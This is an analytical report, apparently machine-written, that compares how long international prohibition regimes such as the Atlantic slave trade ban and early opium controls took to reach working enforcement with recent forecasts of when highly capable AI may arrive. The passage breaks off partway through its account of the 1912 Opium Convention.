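# How Fast Prohibition Regimes Have Formed, Compared with AI Timelines

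## What is being compared: prohibition regimes and AI forecasts

A prohibition regime is a set of international rules, backed by national criminal or administrative law, that bars states, private actors or both from an activity. Governments have built such regimes against the slave trade, narcotics, chemical and biological weapons, the testing and spread of nuclear weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals, landmines, aircraft hijacking and the financing of terrorism. The time this took varied widely. The Atlantic slave trade, for example, continued for more than seventy years after the first organised campaign against it.

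How quickly a regime can form has become a practical question because some AI researchers now want one. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, predicted that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If the forecast is right, governments have about a year to reach one. Other forecasters do not expect AI that outperforms human professionals until around 2050.

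It is easy to go wrong when comparing how long bans took to form with how soon AI milestones are forecast to arrive. The time a ban took depends on the start and end dates chosen, and the time left before an AI milestone depends on which milestone the forecaster had in mind.

### Nadelmann's definition

The term "prohibition regime" comes from the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann. *Global prohibition regimes* (Nadelmann, 1990) examined norms that forbid an activity in both international law and the criminal law of individual states, and that apply to governments and private persons alike. His examples include piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking, aircraft hijacking and the killing of endangered animals. A treaty that binds governments but not their citizens is not a regime in this sense, and neither is a crime that most countries punish without any agreement among them.

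Nadelmann gives two main reasons why such regimes form. The first is practical, because neither one country's police nor two countries acting together can suppress an activity that crosses many borders. The second is moral and emotional. Religious belief, humanitarian feeling, fear, prejudice and the urge to convert others move people to campaign where they have neither money nor power to gain. Whether a regime then suppresses the activity depends on how committed states are, what resources they spend, and how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement. A ban that many states formally support can therefore still fail if the activity is easy to hide.

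According to passages quoted in *Nadelman* (2008), a reader's published notes on Nadelmann's article, most regimes pass through four or five stages. At first, the activity is legal and states often take part in it. Campaigners then redefine it as an evil, and next they press all states to outlaw it. Criminal law and police action follow in much of the world. In some cases, the activity finally shrinks to a remnant in obscure places. In the quoted passages, Nadelmann also observes that global norms typically mirror the criminal laws of the states that have dominated international society, and that states refusing to conform can greatly damage a regime.

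The seven cases call for a somewhat wider definition than his. Governments phased out ozone-depleting chemicals largely through quotas and licences, which are administrative law, and the ban on nuclear tests applies almost entirely to governments. Bans on companies and bans on governments are both relevant because a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, would have to bind the companies that build the leading systems today and the governments that could build them later.

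### How a norm spreads among states

Nadelmann's stages follow the forbidden activity. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) instead describes how a standard of proper behaviour spreads from a few states to nearly all, in a life cycle with three stages.

The first stage is emergence, in which people with strong convictions, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade an initial group of governments, usually through an organisation. The founders of the Red Cross are one example. The second stage is the cascade, in which governments adopt the norm quickly, often without any pressure from their own citizens. They adopt it because other governments praise, criticise or sanction them, and because their leaders want to look legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of. The last stage is internalisation, when the norm has become so ordinary that people no longer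 argue about it, just as nobody now argues about whether slavery is useful.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Their example is women's suffrage. The Seneca Falls Conference took place in 1848, and it was 1930 before twenty states, roughly a third of those then in existence, had given women the vote. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

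They also hypothesise that norms may have been spreading faster in the late twentieth century, thanks to better communications and to international organisations with standing agendas. As evidence, they compare two campaigns. Women's suffrage took eighty years to emerge as a norm and another forty to cascade, while the norm against violence towards women went from emergence to cascade in less than twenty. They say the information is too thin for a firm conclusion, and two cases cannot show a trend.

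The one-third threshold also needs care when applied to bans, because for some bans which states join matters more than how many. A country that gives women the vote fully meets that norm within its borders whatever its neighbours do, but a weapons ban can fail because one producer stays outside it. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for this with the idea of critical states, those without which the purpose of the norm is compromised.

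Not every norm completes the cycle. Many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's votes also organised the temperance movement, which never reached its tipping point. *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics* (Romaniuk and Grice, 2018) describes other scholars' models, which explain the spread of norms through a shared world culture or through a spiral of domestic support and opposition. For timing, the most useful point in Finnemore and Sikkink is their insistence on distinguishing the existence of a norm from a change in behaviour. A ban may be nearly universal as a norm while violations continue.

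### Five dates

This report uses the same five types of date for every case to keep these things separate. An invented example illustrates them. Suppose a group of doctors founds an international league in 1950 to ban a poisonous dye. Governments take little notice for thirty-five years. Then, in 1985, an accident at a dye factory kills several thousand people.

| Date | Definition | The invented dye ban |
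|---|---|---|
| Start of the campaign | The first organised public or diplomatic effort for an international ban | 1950: the league holds its first congress |
| Trigger | The event or shift in policy after which governments negotiate in earnest | 1985: the accident |
| First binding text | The first treaty or binding resolution that contains the ban, dated by its adoption or signature | 1986: thirty states sign a treaty |
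| Entry into force | The day from which the treaty legally binds the states that have ratified it | 1989: enough states have ratified |
| Working enforcement | The point at which violations by the states and actors that matter most are regularly detected and stopped or punished | 2000: inspectors in the large producing countries regularly find and close illegal works |

How long a ban took to form depends on which events mark the start and end. The same ban might have taken one year, counted from the accident that prompted it to the signing of the treaty, or fifty, counted from the first congress of the league that campaigned for it to the day inspectors had the trade under control. Both counts are correct, but an advocate who wants to show that the world can act fast will pick the short one, and a sceptic will pick the long one.

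The five dates are not equally certain. Signatures and entries into force are recorded to the day. The start of a campaign is usually clear to within a year or two, though someone had nearly always complained earlier. Choosing a trigger is a judgement made in hindsight, since many shocking events lead to no negotiation. The date of working enforcement is the least certain because no authority certifies it, and for some cases the best available answer is a range of years or "not yet".

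The date a treaty enters into force can also serve, as Finnemore and Sikkink propose, as a rough marker of the critical mass at which a norm tips, since treaties specify how many states must ratify before the text binds anyone. The date marks commitment, though, and doesn't show whether anyone has stopped the prohibited practice.

### The test

The question for each case is whether the ban reached working enforcement within two, five or ten years, counted once from the start of the campaign and once from the trigger, which gives six answers per case. The invented dye ban gets "no" six times because, even counting from the accident, fifteen years passed before the inspectors had control, although it would have looked very quick if measured by when the treaty was signed.

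Working enforcement is the right endpoint for this comparison because, if the danger lies in anyone building superintelligence at all, a signed treaty that a leading developer can ignore achieves little. By contrast, a treaty that halves a centuries-old cruel practice within a decade is a great success, and the campaign can continue.

Counting from the trigger makes bans seem to form faster than they did, because it leaves out the years in which campaigners drafted texts, trained experts and built the organisations that governments then drew on. Counting from the start of the campaign makes them seem slower, because it includes long stretches when hardly anybody in power was trying to secure a ban. The answer for a given ban ought to lie between the two, and where both lead to the same conclusion, the choice hardly matters.

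The sample is also biased toward success, because the seven cases are mostly bans that came into being. Campaigns that never found their trigger, such as temperance, are missing from it. The speeds in the sample are therefore those of prohibitions that succeeded at least in part, and a new proposal may not succeed.

### What the AI forecasts are forecasts of

The dates in AI forecasts refer to quite different events, but people often mistakenly treat them as dates for the same one.

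The least demanding milestone is the automated coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, April 2026) defines it as the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such a system can take over the coding even if it can't judge which experiments are worth running. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) kept the milestone but clarified what the forecasts assume about government intervention. Some of the forecasters had assumed that no government would slow AI down, while others had not thought much about it. From August on, every date assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

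The November update is mainly about a later stage, the superhuman AI researcher. The AI Futures Project defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A higher stage, top-expert-dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Both November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

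The companies have made statements of their own about automated research. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. That is a goal a firm has set itself, and it carries no probability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did give probabilities, for an AI system that builds its own successor with no human involved; The Decoder (May 2026) reported them in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*

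Two other groups ask about general AI. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast the answers to fixed questions, has two questions on it. The one on "weakly general AI" is settled when a single system passes a short list of tests done on a computer. The one on the "first general AI system" has harder tests, including a task for a robot. The dates below come from the site's question list in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The panel's dates are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100.

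| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability | Years left from December 2026 | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | About 1.5 and 3.5 | Left unclear |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 (Halstead) | About 3 and 8 | As fast as technically feasible |
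| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | Up to 1 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | About 1 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | About 1.3 | A company target |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | AI that builds its successor with no human involved | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 | Up to 1, and 2 | None reported |
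| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | About 1.7 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | About 6 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) | About 21 and 24 | Arrival before 2100 |

### Where the short forecasts come from

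The AI Futures Project's simplest method uses the coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 2 means they work twice as fast. The forecasters assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. The time until the automated coder is then the doubling time multiplied by log₂[(A − 1)/(U − 1)], where U is today's uplift and A is the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder.

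In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, put U at 2, A at 20 and the doubling time at five months. Those values require a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028. The date depends heavily on these inputs. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which the project derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it is late 2027. If U was only 1.04 in August, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and the doubling time is still five months, it is the spring of 2030.

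The staff surveys are weak evidence for so sensitive a calculation. They show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the earlier figure is a median among people chosen for their heavy use of the company's coding tool, the later one is a geometric mean, and both are employees' beliefs about their own speed. Kokotajlo allowed for some of this by choosing the longer doubling time. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, adjusted further. Using the project's model, he got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, then cut these to 60% and 80% to allow for things the model might be missing. His adjusted forecast, which assumes that nobody slows AI down, leaves a 20% chance that the first milestone on the list is more than eight years away.

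Several things changed the forecasters' views between August and November, most of all a report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

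The forecasters then ran several extrapolations. Extending recent gains in "research taste", the skill of judging which research is worth doing, in a straight line puts the superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Projecting Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI carries out gives late 2027, and projecting staff-reported uplift gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs must also match slower progress in May. Most of these methods rely on the same estimate of the same company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The forecasters warn that the modelling may contain errors and call their attempt to explain the model's failure highly preliminary.

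Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that almost nobody outside Anthropic can check the estimate, because the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is alarmed herself, said the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

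Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the strongest case that the short forecasts are too short. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. He argues that benchmark scores overstate what models can do because benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, while real research tasks are messy. The length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied, and the gap is widening.

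Naam and METR measure different things, so their findings do not flatly contradict each other. METR looked at how fast one company's models improve on well-specified tests. Naam looks at how long a task the models at two other companies can finish, and says that Anthropic has not published comparable data. The main question is how long rapid gains on well-specified tests take to become gains on messy work. If the delay is long, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is weaker than assumed in the November forecast.

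The blogger Zvi takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also written in November. He thinks the move towards shorter forecasts is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### The long forecasts, and how much forecasts move

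The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are later partly because its milestone is harder to reach. One lagging occupation is enough to delay it, so an AI could take over coding in 2028 and still not meet the milestone in 2045. The dates are also conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Combining that with the conditional median of 2050 gives, very roughly, a 40% chance by 2050 rather than 50%.

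A higher bar does not explain the whole gap. Top-expert-dominating AI is close to what the institute asked about, and the AI Futures Project gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so the two forecasts do disagree. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and the institute has said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Naam's worry about benchmarks weighs against that conclusion. A reader who doesn't fully trust either source has good reason to treat both 2028 and the 2040s as plausible.

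The short forecasts have also moved in both directions. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that made the project known, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their medians were somewhat later. In November 2025 Gary Marcus pointed out in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo no longer expected it this decade. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. That November, they and their colleagues again forecast 2027, this time for a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone. A treaty schedule based on the project's latest forecast would have needed several revisions in twenty months.

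Kokotajlo and Lifland, who share a model and most of their data, still had not converged by the summer. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI was less than two and a half years away and that the gap between his median and Lifland's had not shrunk. The respondent conceded that this was "somewhat concerning".

None of the dates in the table is a date for superintelligence. The project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a separate milestone, defined as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian news report from January 2026 that relays The Guardian, gives 2034 as the project's horizon for superintelligence at the time. Later that year,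 Kokotajlo put the chance of reaching it by 2029 at about 50%, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. A simple model by Tom Davidson, cited in the November update, gives about a year, but only if AI can keep improving its own software without needing many more chips. Zvi uses the word "superintelligence" differently, for AI that can fully automate AI research, which the project counts as an earlier stage.

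The interval between the milestones may matter more for a ban than any of the dates. If years separate the automated researcher from superintelligence, governments could see the first arrive and still act before the second. If the interval is a few months, as in the fastest scenarios, a ban will come too late unless it is already working when research is automated. The AI Futures Project's recent dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Even a partial pause among the leading companies would give negotiators more time than the table shows.

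## The Atlantic slave trade, 1787 to the 1860s

According to David Eltis's *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* (2007), slave traders put about 12.5 million Africans on ships bound for the Americas from the sixteenth century to the 1860s, and about 10.7 million survived the crossing. In the 1780s the trade was close to its peak. The campaign that ended it took root in Britain, which had the most to lose because its ships carried more captives than those of any other country.

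### From the London committee to the acts of 1807

Quakers petitioned the British Parliament against the trade in 1783 without result. Organised campaigning began in 1787, when abolitionists founded the London Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade to coordinate local groups across the country. They campaigned against the trade rather than slavery itself because they expected slavery to collapse once the supply of new captives stopped. According to *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), by the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, the local groups sent Parliament 102 petitions in 1788, with probably more than 60,000 signatures. They sent another 519 in 1791 and 1792, with about 390,000 signatures, nearly one for every five adult men in the country.

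The House of Commons rejected an abolition bill in 1791 and passed one in 1792, which the House of Lords shelved. The French Revolution then delayed abolition for more than a decade, although by 1792 both sides had thought the cause too popular to hold off for long. British republicans all supported abolition and revolutionary France abolished slavery, so conservatives came to see the campaign as a French idea. The government banned meetings of more than fifty people and arrested reformers, but it left alone the religious societies that ran the abolition campaign. William Wilberforce, their leader in Parliament, introduced bills that failed in 1795, 1796, 1798, 1799, 1804 and 1805.

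Then the ban passed in little more than a year. Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802, which allowed British abolitionists to present abolition as a mark of superiority over France. The victory at Trafalgar in October 1805 had made the empire safer. Prime Minister William Pitt, who voted for abolition but never made it government policy, died in January 1806, and the coalition that replaced him was the first government determined to pass it. In May 1806 Parliament ended the trade to colonies captured from France, which ministers could defend as denying labour to islands likely to be returned to the enemy. An election in November strengthened the Whigs, the more reform-minded of the two main parties, and early in 1807 Parliament banned the rest of the trade.

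This was quick only because campaigners had already spent nearly twenty years making the trade disreputable. Kaufmann and Pape count only about thirty firm abolitionists in the Commons and twenty to thirty-six firm defenders of the West Indian planters. Most members were open to persuasion, so a change of government could decide the outcome.

The United States passed its own act in 1807. It banned slave imports from January 1, 1808, the earliest date the Constitution allowed. Neither country's act bound other countries.

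### Search rights, mixed courts and borrowed flags

British abolitionists expected other governments to follow. While the war with France lasted, the Royal Navy could attack most foreign slavers as enemy shipping, so the question of foreign bans hardly arose. Peace in 1814 removed that justification, and in June the abolitionists collected 750,000 signatures to make the government press for a universal ban in the peace negotiations at Vienna. In February 1815 the powers there declared the trade contrary to humanity and morality, but left the date for stopping it to later negotiation.

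That vagueness mattered because, under the law of the sea, a warship could not stop another country's merchant ship in peacetime, even if it was clearly trading in slaves. Britain had overwhelming naval superiority but still needed consent from each country to search its ships. From 1817, starting with Portugal and Spain, it negotiated treaties that gave each navy some right to search the other's merchant ships.

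Under a full treaty of this kind, the captain of a British cruiser off West Africa could board and search, say, a Spanish schooner. If he found evidence of slaving, he took the ship to a Court of Mixed Commission, such as the one in Sierra Leone, where officials from both countries decided whether to condemn it. The strongest treaties also had an equipment clause, which allowed the court to condemn a ship fitted out for slaving even if it carried no captives. Without that clause, a trader could wait off the coast with an empty hold and take captives aboard after the cruiser had gone.

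Many captives on condemned ships never reached the Americas. Patrick Manning and Yu Liu's statistical study *Research Note on Captive Atlantic Flows* (2020) counts at least 354 slaving voyages from the 1810s to the 1860s that ended back in Africa, mostly after naval capture and mainly in Sierra Leone or on St Helena.

The system failed because slave traders could sail under the flag of any country whose ships the British could not search. Spain did not accept a model treaty until 1835. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and Portugal signed a satisfactory treaty in 1842. Whenever a flag stopped protecting them, slavers switched to another, often the American one, because the United States had banned slave imports but did almost nothing until 1862 to stop slavers from using its flag. In 1841 Britain claimed a more limited "right of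 visit" to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, but it backed down after fierce American protests.

Governments could also withdraw their consent. France agreed to mutual search in 1831, but British seizures of French ships caused so much public anger that Britain had to accept a suspension in 1845. French and American critics suspected that the patrols were a cover for British control of ocean trade. Kaufmann and Pape think this suspicion was wrong, because the naval stations in West Africa were thousands of miles from the sea routes that mattered to Britain. But the fear was reasonable for a rival naval power, and it delayed the campaign by decades.

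Britain responded by spending more on suppression. It kept fewer than ten ships on the West African station before 1835, about fifteen from then until 1843, and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. By the 1840s, according to Eltis, suppression took up a tenth of Britain's naval resources.

### How many people the ships carried after 1807

SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, a database of individual voyages with estimates for missing records, provides the best measure of the gap between law and enforcement. The table below gives its estimates of people embarked in Africa by quarter-century, with averages per decade. The final row covers sixteen years because the estimates end in 1866.

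| Period | People embarked | Average per decade | British carriers | Portuguese and Brazilian carriers | Spanish carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1776–1800 | 2,008,670 | 803,000 | 748,612 | 673,167 | 6,415 |
| 1801–1825 | 1,876,992 | 751,000 | 283,959 | 1,160,601 | 168,087 |
| 1826–1850 | 1,770,978 | 708,000 | 0 | 1,299,969 | 400,728 |
| 1851–1866 | 225,609 | 141,000 | 0 | 9,309 | 215,824 |

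Traders shipped only 12% fewer people across the Atlantic in 1826–1850 than in 1776–1800, although Britain had left the trade and every large slave-trading state had agreed in principle by 1830 to stop. Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish traders carried about a million more people than in the earlier period, offsetting most of the decline in other countries' trade. By a rough estimate, traders shipped slightly more than three million people after the British and American bans, about a quarter of the Atlantic trade's total. This assumes that nearly all British and American voyages in 1801–1825 took place before 1808 and that the rest of the trade in those years was spread evenly.

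Individual decades varied around these averages. Eltis estimates that more than 800,000 enslaved people left Africa in 1821–1830, and well over a million more in the next twenty years. Kaufmann and Pape, who relied on older research, give a lower average of 525,000 a decade for 1811–1850. Manning and Liu, using a different method for filling gaps in the records, estimate volumes about 10% above the database's. These differences are too small to hide the drop in volume that a working ban would have caused.

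The columns for carriers need careful reading because the database evidently does not sort ships by the flags they flew when a cruiser came near. It lists only 476 people under the United States after 1850, when slavers were using the American flag heavily.

Partly enforced prohibition may also have made the voyages worse. Manning and Liu estimate that ships from West Central Africa to the Caribbean carried an average of 352 captives before the 1850s, of whom 89% survived. In the 1850s and 1860s, the average was 686, and 81% survived. The later figures are uncertain because they come from about two dozen documented voyages, but Eltis notes that conditions sometimes got worse once the trade was illegal.

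### Brazil, 1826 to 1852

Brazil bought more captives than any other country in these years and took the longest to reach a ban. According to a glossary on the SlaveVoyages site, Brazil signed a treaty with Britain in 1826 and ratified it in 1827, making the trade illegal from March 1830. Merchants used the advance notice to buy as many people as they could, and the Brazilian trade peaked in 1828 and 1829. A Brazilian enforcement law of 1831 had little effect.

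When Brazil announced in 1845 that it would withdraw from the treaty, the British Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act, which authorised the navy to search Brazilian ships anyway. Five years of searches did not reduce the traffic. By the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the record of the 1780s. Parliament had contributed to this in 1846 by removing the duties that favoured sugar from British colonies, which raised the demand for slaves on the plantations of Brazil and Cuba.

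In June 1850 Britain went much further and sent warships into Brazilian harbours. They burned slave ships and slave depots on shore, and sent parties inland in pursuit. In September Brazil passed a new law against the trade, and at the end of the year its authorities began to arrest slavers. The traffic fell at once to levels not seen for two centuries, as Eltis records, and had ended by 1852.

Kaufmann and Pape attribute this to British coercion and credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80% of the whole Atlantic trade. But according to the College of Charleston's Lowcountry Digital History Initiative, outside pressure became effective only when public opinion inside the importing societies was also changing, and in 1850 Brazilian reformers forced the clampdown with the help of a British blockade of Rio de Janeiro. The SlaveVoyages glossary also cites a stronger Brazilian government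 as a cause. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, which challenges the heroic version of the campaign, concludes that liberals should use force sparingly and think harder about the alternatives.

The dates best fit an explanation that combines British naval force with Brazilian reform. The British navy had full authority over Brazilian ships at sea from 1845, but that did not end the trade. The trade collapsed when Brazilian police acted on land, where they could reach the buyers and financiers. However, Brazilian opinion alone is unlikely to explain why the government, which had known about the trade for two decades, legislated within three months of the attack on its harbours. Nobody knows how long the reformers would have needed without the naval pressure.

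### The United States, Cuba and the last voyages

With Brazil closed, Cuba was the only large market left, and after 1850 Spanish traders carried almost all of the remaining captives. Much of the business moved to New York. John Harris, a historian of this last phase, argues that Brazil's closure changed the inner workings of the illegal trade in the United States, according to the Gotham Center's review, *John Harris's The Last Slave Ships*. Traffickers often escaped arrest, but Harris also blames American foreign policy. Library Journal's review, *The Last Slave Ships*, reports his view that many Americans wanted to annex Cuba and that Washington was strong enough to block international condemnation of its weak enforcement. In 1858 Britain began to pursue slavers in Cuban waters, but stopped when the American reaction raised fears that the United States might seize the island.

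Britain had also tried a cheaper method, spying. The Civil War Monitor's *The Last Slave Ships*, a third review, describes a ring of British spies that included Emilio Sanchez, a Cuban living in New York. The British expected spies to cost a few thousand pounds, less than a third of a cruiser's yearly upkeep, and to do more good than half a dozen cruisers. Sanchez had only a minor effect on the trade.

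American policy changed when the Republicans took power in 1861. Southern slave states were leaving the Union, and their senators had left Congress. In 1862 the United States signed the Lyons–Seward Treaty with Britain, accepting the mutual right of search that American governments had refused for more than forty years. As in London in 1806, the decisive step came about a year after a change of government. Foreign pressure had achieved little until then.

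The treaty stopped slave traders from sheltering under the flag that had been most useful to them, but the trade took five more years to end. The last known slaving voyage reached Cuba in 1867, when the Spanish authorities acted decisively to stop further imports. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative attributes this to abolitionist pressure within Spain's empire and the end of slavery in the United States.

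### Why Britain persisted

Britain kept the campaign going for sixty years, with almost no results for much of that time. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly of disease, and that it cost about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Naval, legal and diplomatic work made up only 0.05 percentage points of that. The rest was mainly business that Britain gave up, such as the trade itself, exports to the West Indies and sugar shipping. The items in their estimate add up to 1.95%, not 1.8%, so the figure is best taken as an order of magnitude.

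Kaufmann and Pape explain Britain's persistence mainly by its domestic politics. The core of the movement was Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as one of several connected evils for which God would punish the nation. That mattered much more to them than losing money on sugar. They were never a majority, but after the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21% of voters, while the gap between the two main parties in the elections from 1835 to 1857 ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points. A government that offended them could lose office, and one did in 1841 after proposing to cut the duty on slave-grown sugar. Kaufmann and Pape call this arrangement a "saintly logroll", in which politicians who don't share a moral cause adopt it because they need its supporters. Habit helped too. The Foreign Office had a Slave Trade Department from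 1821, and by 1850 some politicians thought that giving up would damage national prestige.

On this account, persuasion across borders mattered very little. French contacts harmed the British movement in the 1790s, and British pressure embarrassed French abolitionists in the 1840s. France freed its slaves after its own revolution in 1848. This fits poorly with the idea that norms spread as governments copy and shame one another. Governments did copy one another's words, but nearly all of them condemned the trade decades before they stopped it.

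An older explanation, from the historian Eric Williams, is that West Indian slavery was already declining and abolition suited British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape consider it discredited because British sugar output was at a record high when Parliament acted. Eltis points out that the whole trade ended while slave prices were rising to unprecedented levels, so traders had strong commercial reasons to continue.

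Scholars also disagree about how far the politicians believed in the cause. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports research by Gwee and Tan on the parliamentary votes to end the naval patrols, which found that ideology was the main reason members supported the patrols. Kaufmann and Pape instead emphasize electoral arithmetic. The two explanations are hard to separate because members who believed in abolition were likely to represent voters who did too. Either way, the effort depended on one rich country, Britain, whose politics happened to reward it for sixty years.

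### The five dates

| Date | The Atlantic slave trade |
|---|---|
| Start of the campaign | 1787: abolitionists found the London committee |
| Trigger | 1814: peace in Europe, and a petition that pushes Britain to seek a universal ban |
| First binding text | 1817: British treaties with Portugal and Spain |
| Entry into force | No single date: each treaty bound its own pair of states, and the United States accepted mutual search only in 1862 |
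| Working enforcement | 1850–1852 for Brazil, 1867 for the whole Atlantic |

The 1787 start date is debatable because the London committee wanted a British ban. The first organised push for an international ban came in 1814, and counting from then would make the start and the trigger the same event. The 1817 date is also debatable because some earlier agreements contained promises to stop the trade. However, those agreements lacked the courts and search rights that made the later treaties enforceable.

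The ban on the slave trade took eighty years to reach working enforcement counting from 1787, and fifty-three counting from 1814. If the endpoint is instead the collapse of the Brazilian trade, these figures fall to about sixty-four and thirty-seven. From either starting point, the ban was not working after two, five or ten years. Enforcement came within any of these periods only if the count starts in June 1850, when British warships entered Brazil's harbours, and by then Brazil had been party to a treaty against the trade for twenty-three years.

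## Opium and other narcotics, 1909 to 1961

In 1874, seven years after the last known slaving voyage reached Cuba, the Anti-Opium Society began campaigning against another trade that Britain dominated. For decades, these British reformers worked alongside churches and missionaries to oppose the sale of Indian opium to China, and *The Evolution of the International Control of Narcotic Drugs* (May, 1950) describes impassioned debates on the subject in Parliament. The government had a lot to lose if the trade ended. Britain had fought two wars with China over opium, and the opium monopoly supplied 14% of British India's state income in 1880, according to a summary from the US Office of Justice Programs. Colonial governments across South-East Asia also sold opium to smokers through their own monopolies. In Malaya, these sales covered 53% of the cost of administration, according to *The Historical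 Foundations of the Narcotic Drug Control Regime* (Buxton, 2008).

The United States took up the missionaries' case after it took the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and acquired a network of licensed opium shops, 190 of them in Manila. The American governor, William Howard Taft, wanted to keep the shops and spend the proceeds on education. Charles Brent, the Episcopal bishop of Manila, and Wilbur Crafts, who led the main American missionary organisation, lobbied Washington for an inquiry instead. The inquiry's 1903 report recommended restricting opium to medical use, and the US government gave the islands' 12,000 registered users three years to stop. Brent and Crafts then argued that the ban would fail as long as other countries kept supplying opium, and asked President Theodore Roosevelt to call an international conference.

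### Forty-six governments and one veto each

Thirteen governments met in Shanghai in February 1909. Almost a quarter of Chinese men had used opium in 1906, according to official Chinese figures cited by the UN's drugs office (UNODC, 2009). Most of the colonial powers came because of a compromise that limited delegates to advising their governments, as UNODC's *This day in history* (2009) explains. The British and Dutch wanted regulation, and the Americans wanted prohibition. The meeting made a non-binding recommendation to suppress opium smoking gradually. Several governments had started reforms before it opened so that they would have progress to show. The United States, which had no national drug law, banned imports of smoking opium in 1909 to make its position credible.

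Twelve governments reconvened at The Hague in December 1911 and signed the International Opium Convention on 23 January 1912. Its wording gave them wide discretion. They agreed to confine morphine and cocaine to medical and legitimate purposes, suppress opium smoking gradually, and stop exporting prepared opium at once or "as soon as possible". They agreed only to "examine the possibility" of making illegal possession a crime. Persia, a large grower, reserved the right to go on exporting raw opium to countries that had banned it.

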